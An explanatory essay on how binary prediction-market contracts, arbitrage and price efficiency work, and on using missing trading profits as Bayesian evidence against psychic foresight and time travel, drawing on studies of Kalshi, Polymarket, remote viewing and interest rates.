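# Prediction-market prices as evidence on questions that cannot be tested directly

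## Binary contracts, arbitrage and what an efficient price contains

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts tied to future events, such as an election, an inflation figure or the result of a basketball game. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which opened in 1988, made the idea familiar to economists, and much recent research draws on two newer exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket. Journalists and forecasters use the prices to estimate how likely the events are. Some writers also use them as evidence on claims that nobody can test by experiment. For instance, if time travellers existed, some could get rich by betting on outcomes they already knew, and their bets ought to affect market prices. Whether such an argument works depends on what information a price contains, which depends on how the contracts pay and who trades them.

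### The contract and its payout

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date and $0 otherwise. Traders can buy either a Yes share, which has this payoff, or a No share, which pays $1 if the event does not happen by then.

Take a contract on whether a particular weather station will record a temperature above 35 °C in July. One trader bids 40 cents for a Yes share and another bids 60 cents for a No share. On Polymarket, the exchange matches two bids that add up to $1, locks the money away and creates one new share of each kind (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025, *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*). In mid-July forecasters predict a heatwave, and the price of Yes rises to 70 cents. The first trader could sell now for a profit of 30 cents, but she keeps her share. On 24 July the station records 36 °C. The station's record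 is the resolution source, meaning the measurement, report or vote that decides whether a contract pays. She redeems her share for $1, a profit of 60 cents, and the other trader loses his 60 cents. If the station had recorded nothing above 35 °C in July, he would have received the $1 instead.

A Yes share and a No share on the same contract are worth $1 together, whatever the outcome. On Polymarket, this holds even if traders price the shares badly. According to Polymarket's *How Positions Work*, exactly $1 of collateral backs every pair, and a user can split a dollar into one Yes and one No or merge the two back into a dollar. Polymarket allows for occasional split payouts, in which the two sides divide the dollar between them.

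### Arbitrage

Suppose sellers offer Yes at 55 cents and No at 42. A trader can buy the pair for 97 cents, merge it into $1 and keep 3 cents. The trader needs no opinion about the weather and takes no risk as long as both orders go through. This is arbitrage, which means trading that earns a riskless profit from inconsistent or wrong prices and, in doing so, pushes them toward consistency. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offers, so the next shares cost more, and the profit is gone once the pair costs $1. If buyers instead bid a total of $1.03 for the two shares, a trader can split $1 into a pair and sell both.

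Traders do profit from such gaps. Saguillo and colleagues estimate that between April 2024 and April 2025 Polymarket users made about $5.9 million by buying both sides of a contract for less than $1, and about $40 million from arbitrage of all kinds. Some of those trades probably carried risk, because the estimate counts purchases up to about an hour apart as one arbitrage, and a trader who holds only one side for an hour is betting. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, applied a stricter test to 75 million snapshots of the offers standing on the exchange during 173 basketball games. They counted only gaps that a trader could have exploited for at least a small sum before the game ended, and found seven, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. Their system checked prices only every 3.6 to 5.5 seconds, so it would have missed anything briefer, but in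 these busy markets the prices of the two sides evidently add up to a dollar nearly all the time.

Other gaps last longer because closing them ties up traders' money. In an election with five candidates, one Yes share on each candidate must pay $1 in total, so a trader who buys the full set for 97 cents makes 3 cents. But Polymarket doesn't let traders cash in that set early, so the buyer has to wait for the result. The exchange will convert a set of No shares at once. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, trace about $1.09 million of arbitrage profit to strategies that used this conversion and only $32,000 to full sets that traders held until settlement. They also find that mispricing is more common on the Yes side, which has no such conversion. Economists use the term limits to arbitrage for costs and risks, such as locked-up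 capital, that stop traders from correcting a wrong price.

Arbitrage between Yes and No fixes only the sum of their prices, so it allows prices of 20 and 80 cents as well as 70 and 30. To move Yes from 20 cents to 70, someone has to bet on the temperature in July, which is ordinarily risky. But for a trader who already knows that the station will pass 35 °C, buying Yes at any price below $1 is an arbitrage.

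### Why people read a price as a probability

If an event has probability *p*, a Yes share pays *p* × $1 + (1 − *p*) × $0 on average, which is *p* dollars. A trader who puts the chance of a hot July at 60% should therefore want to buy at any price below 60 cents and to sell at any price above it. If traders with enough money act on that estimate, the price settles at 60 cents.

The argument assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payout. It also treats trading costs as negligible. These costs include fees, the spread between buying and selling prices, and the return that locked-up money could have earned elsewhere. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) argues that this last cost helps keep the prices of contracts on near-impossible events above zero. Finally, the argument assumes free entry, meaning that anyone who notices a wrong price can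 enter the market with enough money to correct it.

Even if traders are risk neutral, the price need not equal their average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) considered risk-neutral traders who disagree and have limited budgets. Each stakes their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose Yes costs 75 cents and No costs 25. Each pair of contracts takes 75 cents from a Yes buyer and 25 from a No buyer, so three quarters of the money must come from people who put the chance above 75%. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, three quarters of the traders hold that view, but the price does not show how far above 75% their estimates are. If they are all just above it and the rest think the event impossible, the average belief is about 56%. If they are all certain of the event and the rest are just below 75%, the average is about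 94%. Under these assumptions, a price π is compatible with any average belief between π² and 2π − π².

This result depends on traders who bet everything they have. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replaced them with cautious ones. In their first model a trader has logarithmic utility, so that each extra dollar matters less the richer the trader is. With wealth *y* and belief *q*, this trader buys

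*y*(*q* − π) / (π(1 − π))

shares, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales balance only when π equals the average of *q*. The proof requires that wealth be unrelated to belief, that no trader be large enough to move the price alone, and that nobody use the contract as insurance. With other degrees of caution and moderately spread opinions, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculate that the price typically stays within about a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is widest near $0 and $1. Manski's objection is sound as logic, then, but it does most damage under an assumption about betting behaviour that few real traders would fit.

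Traders' average belief may still be wrong. The usual check is calibration, which means that about 20% of contracts priced at 20 cents should pay out. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades in sports contracts on Kalshi and found that prices matched payout frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed sharply from them as expiry approached. A price of 20 cents in the last minutes of a game can therefore correspond to a different probability than the same price a day earlier.

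### Efficiency and the information set

A market that priced the chance of a hot July at the historical frequency every year could be perfectly calibrated while ignoring this year's forecast. Market efficiency is the stronger property that prices reflect a given body of information, called the information set. In *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the economist Eugene Fama gave the standard definition of an efficient market as one whose prices always "fully reflect" available information. He grouped tests of efficiency by the type of information they concern.

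In the weak form, the information set contains only past prices. If the weather contract meets this standard, nobody can expect to earn more than the normal return by studying its price chart. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, so the price already reflects the official forecast by the time a reader acts on it. The strong form also includes private information, so even a technician who saw the station's reading before its publication could not profit from it.

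Under the simplifying assumptions above, the efficient price of a binary contract at a given moment is the probability of the event given Φ, the information set at that moment. A larger Φ generally means a different price, and both prices can be efficient, each relative to its own information set. A claim that a price is efficient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the information set.

Competition is supposed to bring this about. John Cochrane, a finance economist writing for Chicago Booth about Fama's work, describes the process: when a signal of higher future value is not yet in the price, traders buy on it and bid the price up until it is. Fama showed that a market with no trading costs, free information and full agreement about what the information means would be efficient, and added that real markets can come close without meeting these conditions. He called full efficiency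 an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. In 1970 he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms in stock markets and only limited evidence against the strong form. Cochrane is blunter about the last. Share prices usually jump when inside information comes out, so the information cannot have been fully in the price before. (Verdicts of this sort also rest on a model of what the correct price should be, a difficulty known as the joint-hypothesis problem.)

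An efficient market is "not supposed to be clairvoyant", as Cochrane puts it. The efficient price of a contract on a fair coin toss is 50 cents, and it will miss the outcome by 50 cents every time. Before the result of the May 2025 papal election was known, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV, a chance of between 1% and 2% (CNN, 2025). The favourite on Polymarket, Pietro Parolin, stood at 28% (CoinDesk, 2025). CNN and CoinDesk both treated the result as a failure of the markets. They may be right, but a single election cannot establish that. The cardinals deliberate and vote in secret, the field was wide, and even the favourite was more likely than not to lose. Given what the public knew, 1% could have been a fair price for Prevost. Showing otherwise would require either evidence that many comparable long shots won more often than their prices implied,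 or public information that traders had overlooked.

### Reading the level and reading the pattern

In most uses of prediction markets, the level of a price is taken as the market's estimate of the probability of the event named in the contract. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) is a careful example. It uses Kalshi's separate contracts on whether monthly US consumer price inflation will exceed 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and so on. If "above 0.2%" trades at 70 cents and "above 0.3%" at 45, the difference implies a 25% chance that the figure lands between the two. Repeating the subtraction for every neighbouring pair gives a whole distribution. The averages of these distributions had a root-mean-square error of 0.169 percentage points against the published figures, compared with 0.331 for a forecast that repeated the previous month's number. The method needs the assumptions about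 risk, costs and liquidity, but the statistics office publishes the answer each month, so anyone can check how much error they introduce.

The less familiar use is to examine the pattern of prices for a trace that some further claim would leave if it were true. The contracts need not mention that claim. If anyone listed a contract on whether somebody will demonstrate a time machine by 2040, it would give a price level to read. In *Why the Future Isn't Trading*, Awad (2026) instead looks at contracts on ordinary events. Awad argues that if a person from the future could return to our own past, that person would buy the winning side of such contracts until no profit remained. Prices would then be degenerate, at exactly $0 or $1, from the moment trading opened. Observed prices are interior, strictly between $0 and $1, and move toward $0 or $1 only as news arrives. Awad takes this as evidence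 against time travel of that kind.

An inference from the pattern of prices needs stronger premises than an inference from their level. It requires that, if the claim were true, somebody would have the relevant knowledge, be able to reach this market, want the money and trade enough to shift the price visibly. These are auxiliary assumptions, meaning premises other than the claim under test that are needed to derive the predicted price pattern. A fee or a little risk aversion might move the price of an inflation contract by a few cents and still leave its level useful as an estimate. But if a time traveller cannot open an account, they leave no trace in the prices, and ordinary-looking prices then have no bearing on whether time travel is possible. Because the knowledge is private, the argument also relies on something close to strong-form efficiency, the version with the weakest support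 in Fama's survey and in Cochrane's account of inside information.

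## How a missing profit can count against a claim

Awad's argument about time travellers is one of a wider group in which a writer doubts a claim because nobody is making money from it. Another is an xkcd webcomic strip, transcribed in explain xkcd's *The Economic Argument*. Its table pairs each "crazy phenomenon" with a business that would profit from it if it worked: oil prospecting for dowsing, financial planning for astrology and tarot, cheaper health care for homeopathy. Companies in those businesses don't use these phenomena. The last two rows are relativity, which makers of GPS devices do use, and quantum electrodynamics, which chip designers use. These rows are evidence that companies will adopt a strange theory when it pays. According to the strip, anyone who still believes in the other phenomena ends up arguing that "modern capitalism isn't that ruthlessly profit-focused". The caption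 excludes money made by selling the phenomenon to believers, so an astrologer's fees don't count as evidence that astrology can predict share prices.

### The argument and its assumptions

Applied to a market, the argument has five steps:

1. If the claim is true, somebody could profit from a certain trade.
2. Somebody who could profit from the trade would make it.
3. The trading would leave a pattern in prices.
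4. The pattern is absent.
5. So the claim is probably false.

The first three steps depend on the same four auxiliary assumptions as Awad's argument: a suitable agent exists, has access to the market, wants money, and trades heavily enough to move the price by more than its ordinary fluctuations.

Each of these assumptions can fail. When the economist Art Carden argued on Econlib (2014) that the lack of time-travelling arbitrageurs makes time travel doubtful, his readers disputed the assumptions. Several replied that nobody could travel back to a date before the time machine was invented, so travellers could not get here yet. One expected governments to outlaw currency exchange between eras. Another thought that people in an age of plenty would not bother with the money, and another that travellers had found better opportunities for profit.

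The readers' replies were logically permissible. The price pattern follows from the claim and the four assumptions together, so its absence shows only that at least one of the five is false. A defender can always keep the claim by giving up an assumption. How much this weakens the defender's position depends on whether anyone can check the assumption separately. The philosopher Elliott Sober complained that arguments for intelligent design need untestable premises before they predict anything, and Sudduth, who writes on the philosophy of religion, makes a similar complaint about arguments for life after death from the reports of mediums. The motives of time travellers are about as hard to investigate. But if a living person claims to foresee prices, a researcher can give them a trading account and see whether they make a profit.

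### The Bayesian form

Probabilities show how much a missing pattern should matter when the assumptions are uncertain. Bayes' rule gives

odds of the claim afterwards = odds before × P(no trace | claim true) / P(no trace | claim false).

Suppose that, if the claim is true, a suitable agent exists with probability 0.5, has access with probability 0.5, wants money with probability 0.8 and trades visibly with probability 0.9. If these are independent, the trace appears with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.18 and is absent with probability 0.82. Suppose also that nothing else could produce the trace, so it never appears if the claim is false. Its absence then multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.82. A reader who gave the claim a 1% chance should now give it about 0.8%.

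The same calculation shows how much the missing trace lowers the probability of each assumption if the claim is true. The chance that a suitable agent exists drops from 50% to 39%, and so does the chance of access. The other two assumptions were more likely to begin with and drop less. The chance that the agent wants money falls from 80% to 76%, and the chance of visible trading falls from 90% to 88%.

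If a true claim would leave a trace with probability 0.999, the absence of that trace divides the odds by 1,000 and lowers a 1% prior to about 1 in 100,000. A reduction that large is hard to reach when the trace depends on four uncertain assumptions. Even a tenfold reduction requires all four to hold together with probability 0.9, or about 97% each. The absence is also weaker evidence if the trace has other causes. Insiders who know an outcome early can move a price just as a psychic would. If they produce the pattern 5% of the time when the claim is false, the multiplier in the example rises from 0.82 to 0.86.

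These results bear on the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Sober examined it in 2009 using fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, and he asked whether failing to find one is evidence that they don't. He measured the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. Suppose, for illustration, that intermediates certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, that they existed with probability 0.1 if not, and that searchers would find a trace of an existing intermediate 1% of the time. Finding one multiplies the odds of shared ancestry by 10. Finding none multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The saying is therefore strictly false, but a failed search of this kind is very weak evidence.

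An essay on Read the Sequences reaches the same rule by a different argument. A claim's current probability is a weighted average of its probability after seeing the evidence and its probability after not seeing it, so if seeing the evidence would raise the probability, not seeing it must lower it. In the essay's example, a trace would prove the claim, but the reader expected only a 0.18% chance of finding one. In the other 99.82% of cases, the reader finds no trace and the claim's probability falls slightly.

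In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the probabilistic view on the grounds that geologists and palaeontologists appeal to missing evidence even where they had little expectation of finding any. Brewer thinks the appeal is warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses. This fits the numbers above better than the objection might suggest. A missing trace that lowers the probability of the claim from 1% to 0.8% and the probability of access from 50% to 39% is mostly a reason to investigate access.

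### Why thousands of contracts add little

Repeating a weak test strengthens the evidence only to the extent that the repeats are independent. Exchanges have listed many thousands of binary contracts. If each one independently multiplied the odds by 0.82, a hundred would reduce the odds by a factor of about 400 million.

But the contracts are not independent tests. If no agent exists, or the agent cannot reach the market or doesn't want money, the trace will be missing from every contract at once. In the example those three assumptions hold together with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Only the fourth, visible trading, plausibly varies from one contract to the next. With *n* contracts the probability of seeing no trace anywhere, if the claim is true, is

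0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1ⁿ.

The figure is 0.82 with one contract and 0.802 with two, and it can't fall below 0.80 however many contracts are added. Ten thousand ordinary-looking prices therefore lower the 1% prior to about 0.8%, almost exactly what one price does.

Sober discusses a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington that fits this situation. A net with wide holes catches only large fish, whatever the lake contains, so a catch of large fish is no evidence that small ones are absent. Casting the same net ten thousand times does not help, but using a finer net would. The equivalent of a finer net for markets is a place where the shared assumptions are more likely to hold or would fail for different reasons. For example, someone who could not open a prediction-market account might still be able to buy a lottery ticket or enter a casino.

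### Psychic foresight at the roulette table

Claims of psychic foresight are easier to test this way than claims of time travel, because their supporters attribute the ability to ordinary living people. In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the social psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, eight of which gave statistically significant results. In the first, 100 Cornell students looked at two curtains on a screen and clicked on the one they felt had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, students chose the correct side 53.1% of the time. For all other pictures the rate was 49.8%, indistinguishable from chance.

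Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, calculated how a psychic with that hit rate would do at French roulette. The wheel has 18 red numbers, 18 black numbers and a zero, on which bets on either colour lose. The psychic starts with €100, bets €10 on a colour each spin, and stops on going broke or reaching €1 million. The psychic has a 48.6% chance of reaching €1 million, while an ordinary player has effectively none.

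After allowing for the zero, the psychic gains an average of 33 cents a spin, so winning the million would take about three million spins, or nearly six years at one a minute, rather than the night out that Wagenmakers and colleagues describe. A player who raised their stakes in proportion to their winnings could reach the million in roughly 17,000 spins, if the table limits allowed it. The error affects how soon the profit would appear but doesn't undermine the argument.

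The argument also works without a dedicated gambler. Bem suggested that people use psychic information unconsciously in a wide variety of everyday tasks. If roulette players in general called colours at 53.1%, casinos would lose about 3.3% of the money staked on colours, instead of winning the 2.7% expected from the odds. This would happen even if the players didn't know about the ability and weren't trying to exploit it, yet casinos make steady profits.

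Wagenmakers and colleagues conclude that either the effect works in psychology laboratories but not in casinos, or it is absent or too small to overcome the house's advantage. The first option is still possible given Bem's results. If only erotic pictures produce the effect, we shouldn't expect it to help people predict roulette. The casino argument is therefore strong against a general ability to sense the future but much weaker against one this narrow.

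### Trading silver by remote viewing

Someone who could foresee only which object they will be shown could still make money, because an experimenter can tie each object to a price movement. In associative remote viewing, the experimenter picks two very different-looking objects, such as a pencil and an apple, and assigns one to a rise in the market and the other to a fall. A "viewer" tries to describe the object they will be shown the next day, a judge decides which object the description fits better, and a trader buys or sells accordingly. After the market closes, the experimenter shows the viewer only the object that matches what the price did. A viewer who could foresee that object would therefore reveal the price movement in advance.

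In *The First Decade of Remote-Viewing Research and Operations at SRI*, Russell Targ recalls that psychic researchers constantly had to explain why they weren't making money on the stock market. Two teams used remote viewing to forecast silver futures in 1982, and *Stock Market Prediction Using Associative Remote Viewing by Inexperienced Remote Viewers* (Smith, Laham and Moddel, 2014) summarises both attempts. Harold Puthoff ran 30 trials with seven novices, who described the correct object in 127 of 202 attempts, or 63%. Trading on a form of majority vote earned his investor about $250,000. Targ worked with an investor and an experienced psychic, Keith Harary. All nine of their forecasts were correct, and the group made $120,000.

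Later results were mixed. According to Smith and colleagues, Targ and Harary's repeat the following year failed. Supporters blame the failure on a shorter interval between trials, which meant that viewers began a new trial before seeing the result of the last. In 1995 Targ went back to the original procedure and again reported a significant success. Between 1998 and 2011 Greg Kolodziejzyk ran 5,677 trials and was right in 52.65% of them. He raised his success rate on the market questions above 70% by combining trials and weighting them by confidence, and he made $146,587, about $11,000 a year.

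Smith and colleagues ran their own trial in late 2008 with nine students and a professor. The group correctly predicted the direction of the Dow Jones index all seven times, which would happen by luck once in 128 attempts. The judges followed no set procedure for matching sketches to photographs, though they did not know which photograph stood for a rise. Options trades turned $10,000 into about $26,000 over the first five predictions. The last two trades lost money even though the predictions were right, partly because of a timing error that cost about $12,000. In Germany, Mueller, Mueller and Wittmann (2019) reported 38 correct predictions out of 48 for the DAX share index.

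*Project Firefly* (Katz, Fendley and Grgic, 2018) describes the largest attempt, which aimed to "create wealth aggressively" by trading currencies. The organisers sized their bets by the Kelly method, which stakes a larger share of the fund when the expected advantage is larger. Katz and colleagues report that more than 60 viewers contributed 177 predictions over 14 months and that the project lost most of its investors' money.

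The successes are weak evidence of foresight, although they appear to contradict the fourth step of the argument because somebody made a profit. Nine correct calls in a row will happen by luck once in 512 attempts, and nobody knows how many attempts there have been. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that some private researchers have kept their findings to themselves. Groups that lose money also have less reason to publish.

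A real advantage should also persist, and the profits from it should grow. Somebody who called even-money bets correctly 79% of the time, the rate that Mueller and colleagues found, and staked the Kelly fraction each time could in principle turn $1 into more than $2 billion in 120 trades, although the orders would become large enough to move the market long before that. The reported profits are far smaller, and the largest is still Puthoff's quarter of a million dollars in 1982. Even *Psi for Financial Gain*, an article in the sympathetic Psi Encyclopedia, reports that later attempts did not maintain the early success. Luck and selective reporting would produce the same pattern of a few early wins followed by patchy results.

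Direct experiments also count against psychic foresight. Muhmenthaler, Dubravac and Meier (2022), in *The Future Failed*, repeated three of Bem's experiments on a large scale and found no evidence of precognition. A 2023 update to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) reports that Bem and other believers then joined sceptics in a replication under strict controls, which also found no effect. Psychic foresight is one of the few cases where the missing-profit argument can be compared with laboratory tests of the same claim.

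### How small an advantage could stay hidden

A defender could still propose a weaker ability, whose profits would not exceed trading costs. On a contract priced at 50 cents, a trader who is right 53.1% of the time gains an average of 3.1 cents a share before costs. Until 20 November 2026, Polymarket charged traders who accepted a standing offer a fee of *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) per share, where *p* is the price and *r* depends on the subject. A 2022 filing by Kalshi gives the same formula with *r* = 0.07, or 1.75 cents a share at a price of 50 cents. InGame (2026) lists that charge as still current, alongside a flat 2 cents at the broker Robinhood.

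| Cost of buying a share worth 50 cents | Hit rate needed to break even | Left over at a 53.1% hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fee (Polymarket, geopolitics) | 50% | 3.1 cents |
| 1 cent (Polymarket, politics) | 51% | 2.1 cents |
| 1.75 cents (Kalshi; Polymarket, crypto) | 51.75% | 1.35 cents |
| 2 cents (Robinhood) | 52% | 1.1 cents |
| 1.75 cents, plus 1 cent for the spread | 52.75% | 0.35 cents |

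Bem's 53.1% hit rate is above the break-even rate in every row. It would also be enough to profit at roulette, where Wagenmakers and colleagues put the break-even rate at 51.4%, but not in Project Firefly, which needed 55%. An ability would fail to produce a profit on Kalshi only if its hit rate were below about 51.75%, or somewhat higher in a thinly traded contract with a wide spread. Betting on long shots makes little difference, because the value of a weak signal falls in about the same proportion as the fee. At a price of 10 cents, a signal with 53.1% accuracy is worth about 1.2 cents and the fee is 0.6 cents.

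Pooling people's guesses can make a much weaker ability profitable. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that if 1,000 people are each right 51% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. By the same reasoning, 1,000 people who are each right only 50.07% of the time could cover Kalshi's fee. Independence is doubtful, since people trying to sense the same event might well make the same mistakes, but if their errors were independent, only a minute ability would fail to produce a profit.

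Small advantages are also hard for traders to notice in their own results. With 1.35 cents of profit on a 50-cent share, a trader would need about 5,500 separate bets to distinguish the gain from luck by two standard deviations. Someone with Bem's hit rate could lose money for a month and reasonably give up. Even if such people did trade, their effect on the price would be hard to detect, because knowledge that is right 53.1% of the time justifies moving a 50-cent contract only to 53.1 cents, an interior price like any other. Weak foresight would be easier to find in the long-run accounts of individual traders than in prices.

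## Interest rates and contract prices as tests for time travel

A psychic who is right 53.1% of the time would affect prices only slightly, if at all. A time traveller who already knew the result would be right every time, so the effect should be much larger. Reinganum (1986), in *Is time travel impossible?*, used this idea to argue from interest rates that nobody will ever build a cheap time machine. Awad's March 2026 paper applies it to binary contracts.

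### The savings account

Reinganum, a finance professor, leaves physics aside and assumes that people prefer more wealth to less, that trading costs nothing, and that a traveller can reach any date instantly and for free. The traveller deposits $100 in a savings account in 1985 at 10% a year, jumps to 1992, withdraws $100 × 1.1⁷ = $194.87 and repeats the process. If each round starts again in 1985, the second turns $194.87 into $379.75, and ten rounds turn the original $100 into about $79,000. The traveller gets the interest without waiting and can spend it in any year, including 1985.

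If time travel were inexpensive, travellers would deposit money in the past and collect the interest later, until their deposits had pushed the interest rate down. The profit would disappear only when $100 deposited in 1985 was still $100 in 1992, so the nominal interest rate (the rate before adjusting for inflation) would have to be zero at all times. Actual rates are not zero, and Reinganum takes this as strong evidence that inexpensive time travel has never existed and never will. The date of the invention makes no difference, because travellers from the 25th century would still visit the 1980s to earn the interest.

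Time travel would also eliminate negative returns. Suppose an asset costs $100 in one period and $50 in the next. A traveller can buy it in the later period for $50, carry it back and sell it for $100. Alternatively, the traveller can sell it short, by borrowing it and selling it in the first period, then jump forward and buy the replacement for $50. Each trade earns $50. Every financial asset would therefore have to return exactly zero, and Reinganum notes that no asset could then be risky. Because the argument applies to all financial assets and not only to bank deposits, a few years of near-zero interest would not confirm it as long as share prices kept moving.

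The same reasoning rules out inflation. If a government prints money and prices rise, a traveller can sell goods at the higher prices, take the money back to the earlier period and buy more goods than they sold. They can then carry these goods forward and repeat the trade at a profit until prices in the two periods are equal. Reinganum also argues that an economy could function with zero interest. People would still save if they wanted to spend their income later than they earned it, and firms would invest more than they do now because any project with a positive return would be worth doing.

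### Expensive trips and lone travellers

Reinganum offers two ways to relax the strong assumption that time travel is free. Research grants might pay for developing the machine, so that each further trip costs almost nothing. Or trips might be expensive but have a maximum price. If interest rates always stay above some positive minimum and time has no end, a deposit left long enough will exceed any such maximum. At 1% a year, $100 would cover a $1 billion trip after about 1,620 years.

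A footnote lists two exceptions. Rates could fluctuate around zero by amounts too small to repay a trip, or they could stay positive but shrink toward zero so quickly that no deposit ever covered the fare. Another practical difficulty is that no existing bank is anywhere near 1,620 years old. Mills (2023), in *The Economics of Time Travel*, adds that our era may not be worth the cost of a visit. If the fare were substantial, travellers would remove only the largest differences between periods and leave a modest interest rate alone. Positive rates are therefore good evidence against cheap time travel but much weaker evidence against expensive time travel.

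Suppose instead that travel is free but only one person owns a machine. Each new deposit lowers the rate, so this traveller may prefer to stop early. For example, say the rate starts at 10% and falls by 0.1 percentage points, on all deposits, for every $1 billion deposited. A deposit of $50 billion earns 5%, or $2.5 billion a year, while one of $100 billion earns nothing. The traveller stops at $50 billion, and everyone else sees a 5% interest rate that looks normal.

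Reinganum accepts this, with one exception. If the traveller can negotiate a separate rate on each deposit, which economists call perfect price discrimination, a further deposit doesn't lower the rate on earlier ones, so the traveller continues until the last deposit earns zero. Only that last deposit has a zero rate, so a historian looking through the bank's books would still find mostly positive rates. A single owner of a time machine could therefore go undetected by this test, with or without price discrimination.

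### The same argument with a binary contract

Awad replaces the savings account with a contract on a causally inert event, meaning one whose outcome does not depend on the market price. The temperature at a weather station in July is an example. The argument uses the four assumptions introduced earlier: a suitable agent exists, has access to the market, wants money, and trades enough to move the price.

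Awad's test needs only one such agent in the entire future. The agent must travel within a single timeline, so that the result they remember is the one that will happen. Awad accepts that the test would not detect travel into a branching history. General relativity permits closed timelike curves, paths through space and time that lead back to their own past, but the traveller's path must also pass through the time and place of the market.

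Awad concludes that, if the assumptions hold, every contract on a causally inert event has a degenerate price ($0 or $1) from the moment it opens until it resolves. Suppose Yes trades at 60 cents and the traveller knows that the station will pass 35 °C. Each share brings a guaranteed gain of 40 cents, so the traveller buys everything on offer at 60. The next shares cost 61 cents and bring 39. Buying remains profitable at every price below $1, so no interior price can last. If the station will stay below 35 °C, the traveller buys No instead, and Yes falls to $0. The traveller can choose when to arrive, so they can start buying when the contract opens. A single interior price on one such contract would therefore show that either the time-travel hypothesis or one of the assumptions is false.

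Trading fees make little difference to a buyer who is certain to win. On a winning share bought at price *p*, Kalshi's fee leaves a profit of

(1 − *p*) − 0.07*p*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*)(1 − 0.07*p*).

The traveller's gain exceeds the fee at every price below $1. Buying 1,000 shares at 99 cents, for example, gains $10 and incurs a fee of 70 cents. A flat fee of 2 cents a share would remove the profit at 98 cents and above. Ordinary traders are deterred from buying at such prices because their capital would be locked up, but the traveller can jump straight to the day the contract pays, as with the savings account. Once fees are included, the argument implies a price within a few cents of $0 or $1.

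Awad considers this a sharper test than the one based on interest rates, for three reasons. It needs only one profit-seeking traveller rather than a competitive industry of them. Anyone can compare its prediction with published prices. And the traveller has no reason to hold back. In Awad's view, somebody who fully exploited interest rates would wreck the financial system and their own source of profit, so they would sensibly hold back, whereas a share in a weather contract pays $1 whether or not anyone notices the odd price.

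The claim about a lone traveller has some support in Reinganum's own analysis. On an exchange with an order book, which is a public list of standing offers, a buyer takes each offer at its own price, such as some shares at 60 cents and then some at 61. Buying at 61 cents does not raise the cost of the shares already bought at 60. This resembles the case of perfect price discrimination, in which even a single traveller keeps trading until the last trade earns nothing. The resemblance ends when the standing offers run out, because new sellers will have seen the price rise and will ask for higher prices.

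### Whether the exchange would take the order

Awad also relies on the idea that a market built on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single party controls, cannot reject a valid trade. This is not true of Polymarket, which settles trades on a blockchain but has an operator match the orders first. Polymarket's *Error Codes* include messages for addresses banned from trading, for a pause in all trading, and for periods when users may cancel orders but not place new ones.

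These controls are a weak defence of the time-travel hypothesis. A banned traveller could open another account or pay a local resident to trade. The argument requires only one traveller to get an order through, and Polymarket fills a huge number of orders from people it knows little about.

A time traveller would also need money to trade, but someone who is always right could start with very little. Twenty winning bets in a row at 50 cents, staking the full balance each time, turn $1 into more than $1 million, if other traders will take the opposite side. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, the economist Joshua Gans recalls that a referee raised the question of money about his short paper on market efficiency and time travel. The referee asked whether a traveller who arrived naked, as in the *Terminator* films, would have anything to trade with, which Gans treated as a joke about fiction.

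### Every contract, or at least one

In the paper's conclusion, Awad writes that time travel implies the collapse of *all* prediction-market prices to $0 or $1, but elsewhere Awad argues only that a traveller could probably reach *at least one* market.

The weaker version appears in a comparison with Stephen Hawking's party for time travellers, which nobody attended and for which he sent the invitations afterwards. Awad considers the party almost uninformative because travellers might have been unable to reach that one point in space and time. Prediction markets cover many places and dates, so travellers are more likely to be able to reach at least one of them. This argument is reasonable but limited, because all the markets in question are on Earth and most opened within the past few years.

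Different evidence would refute "every contract" and "at least one". A single interior price refutes "every contract", and such prices are easy to find. But time travel implies that version only if travellers can reach every market and choose to trade in every contract, which a believer in time travel can easily deny. If a traveller came back once, bought shares in ten contracts and never traded again, the claim about every contract would be false even though time travel was real.

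To refute the claim that time travellers have traded in at least one market on Polymarket, a researcher would need to examine nearly all of the roughly 735,000 markets it had created by March 2026. If travellers had traded in ten of them, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all ten about 87% of the time. But if they had traded in one market out of every hundred, a random sample of 500 would include at least one of those markets more than 99% of the time.

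Awad's evidence fits the strong version, but the conclusion readers will care about needs the weak one. We could connect the two by assuming that travellers are greedy enough that anyone who can reach one contract will go on to trade in all the others. This isn't absurd, because a person with a list of results could let a computer program do the trading, but it assumes much more than the existence of one agent who wants to make a profit.

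### What the price record would have to show

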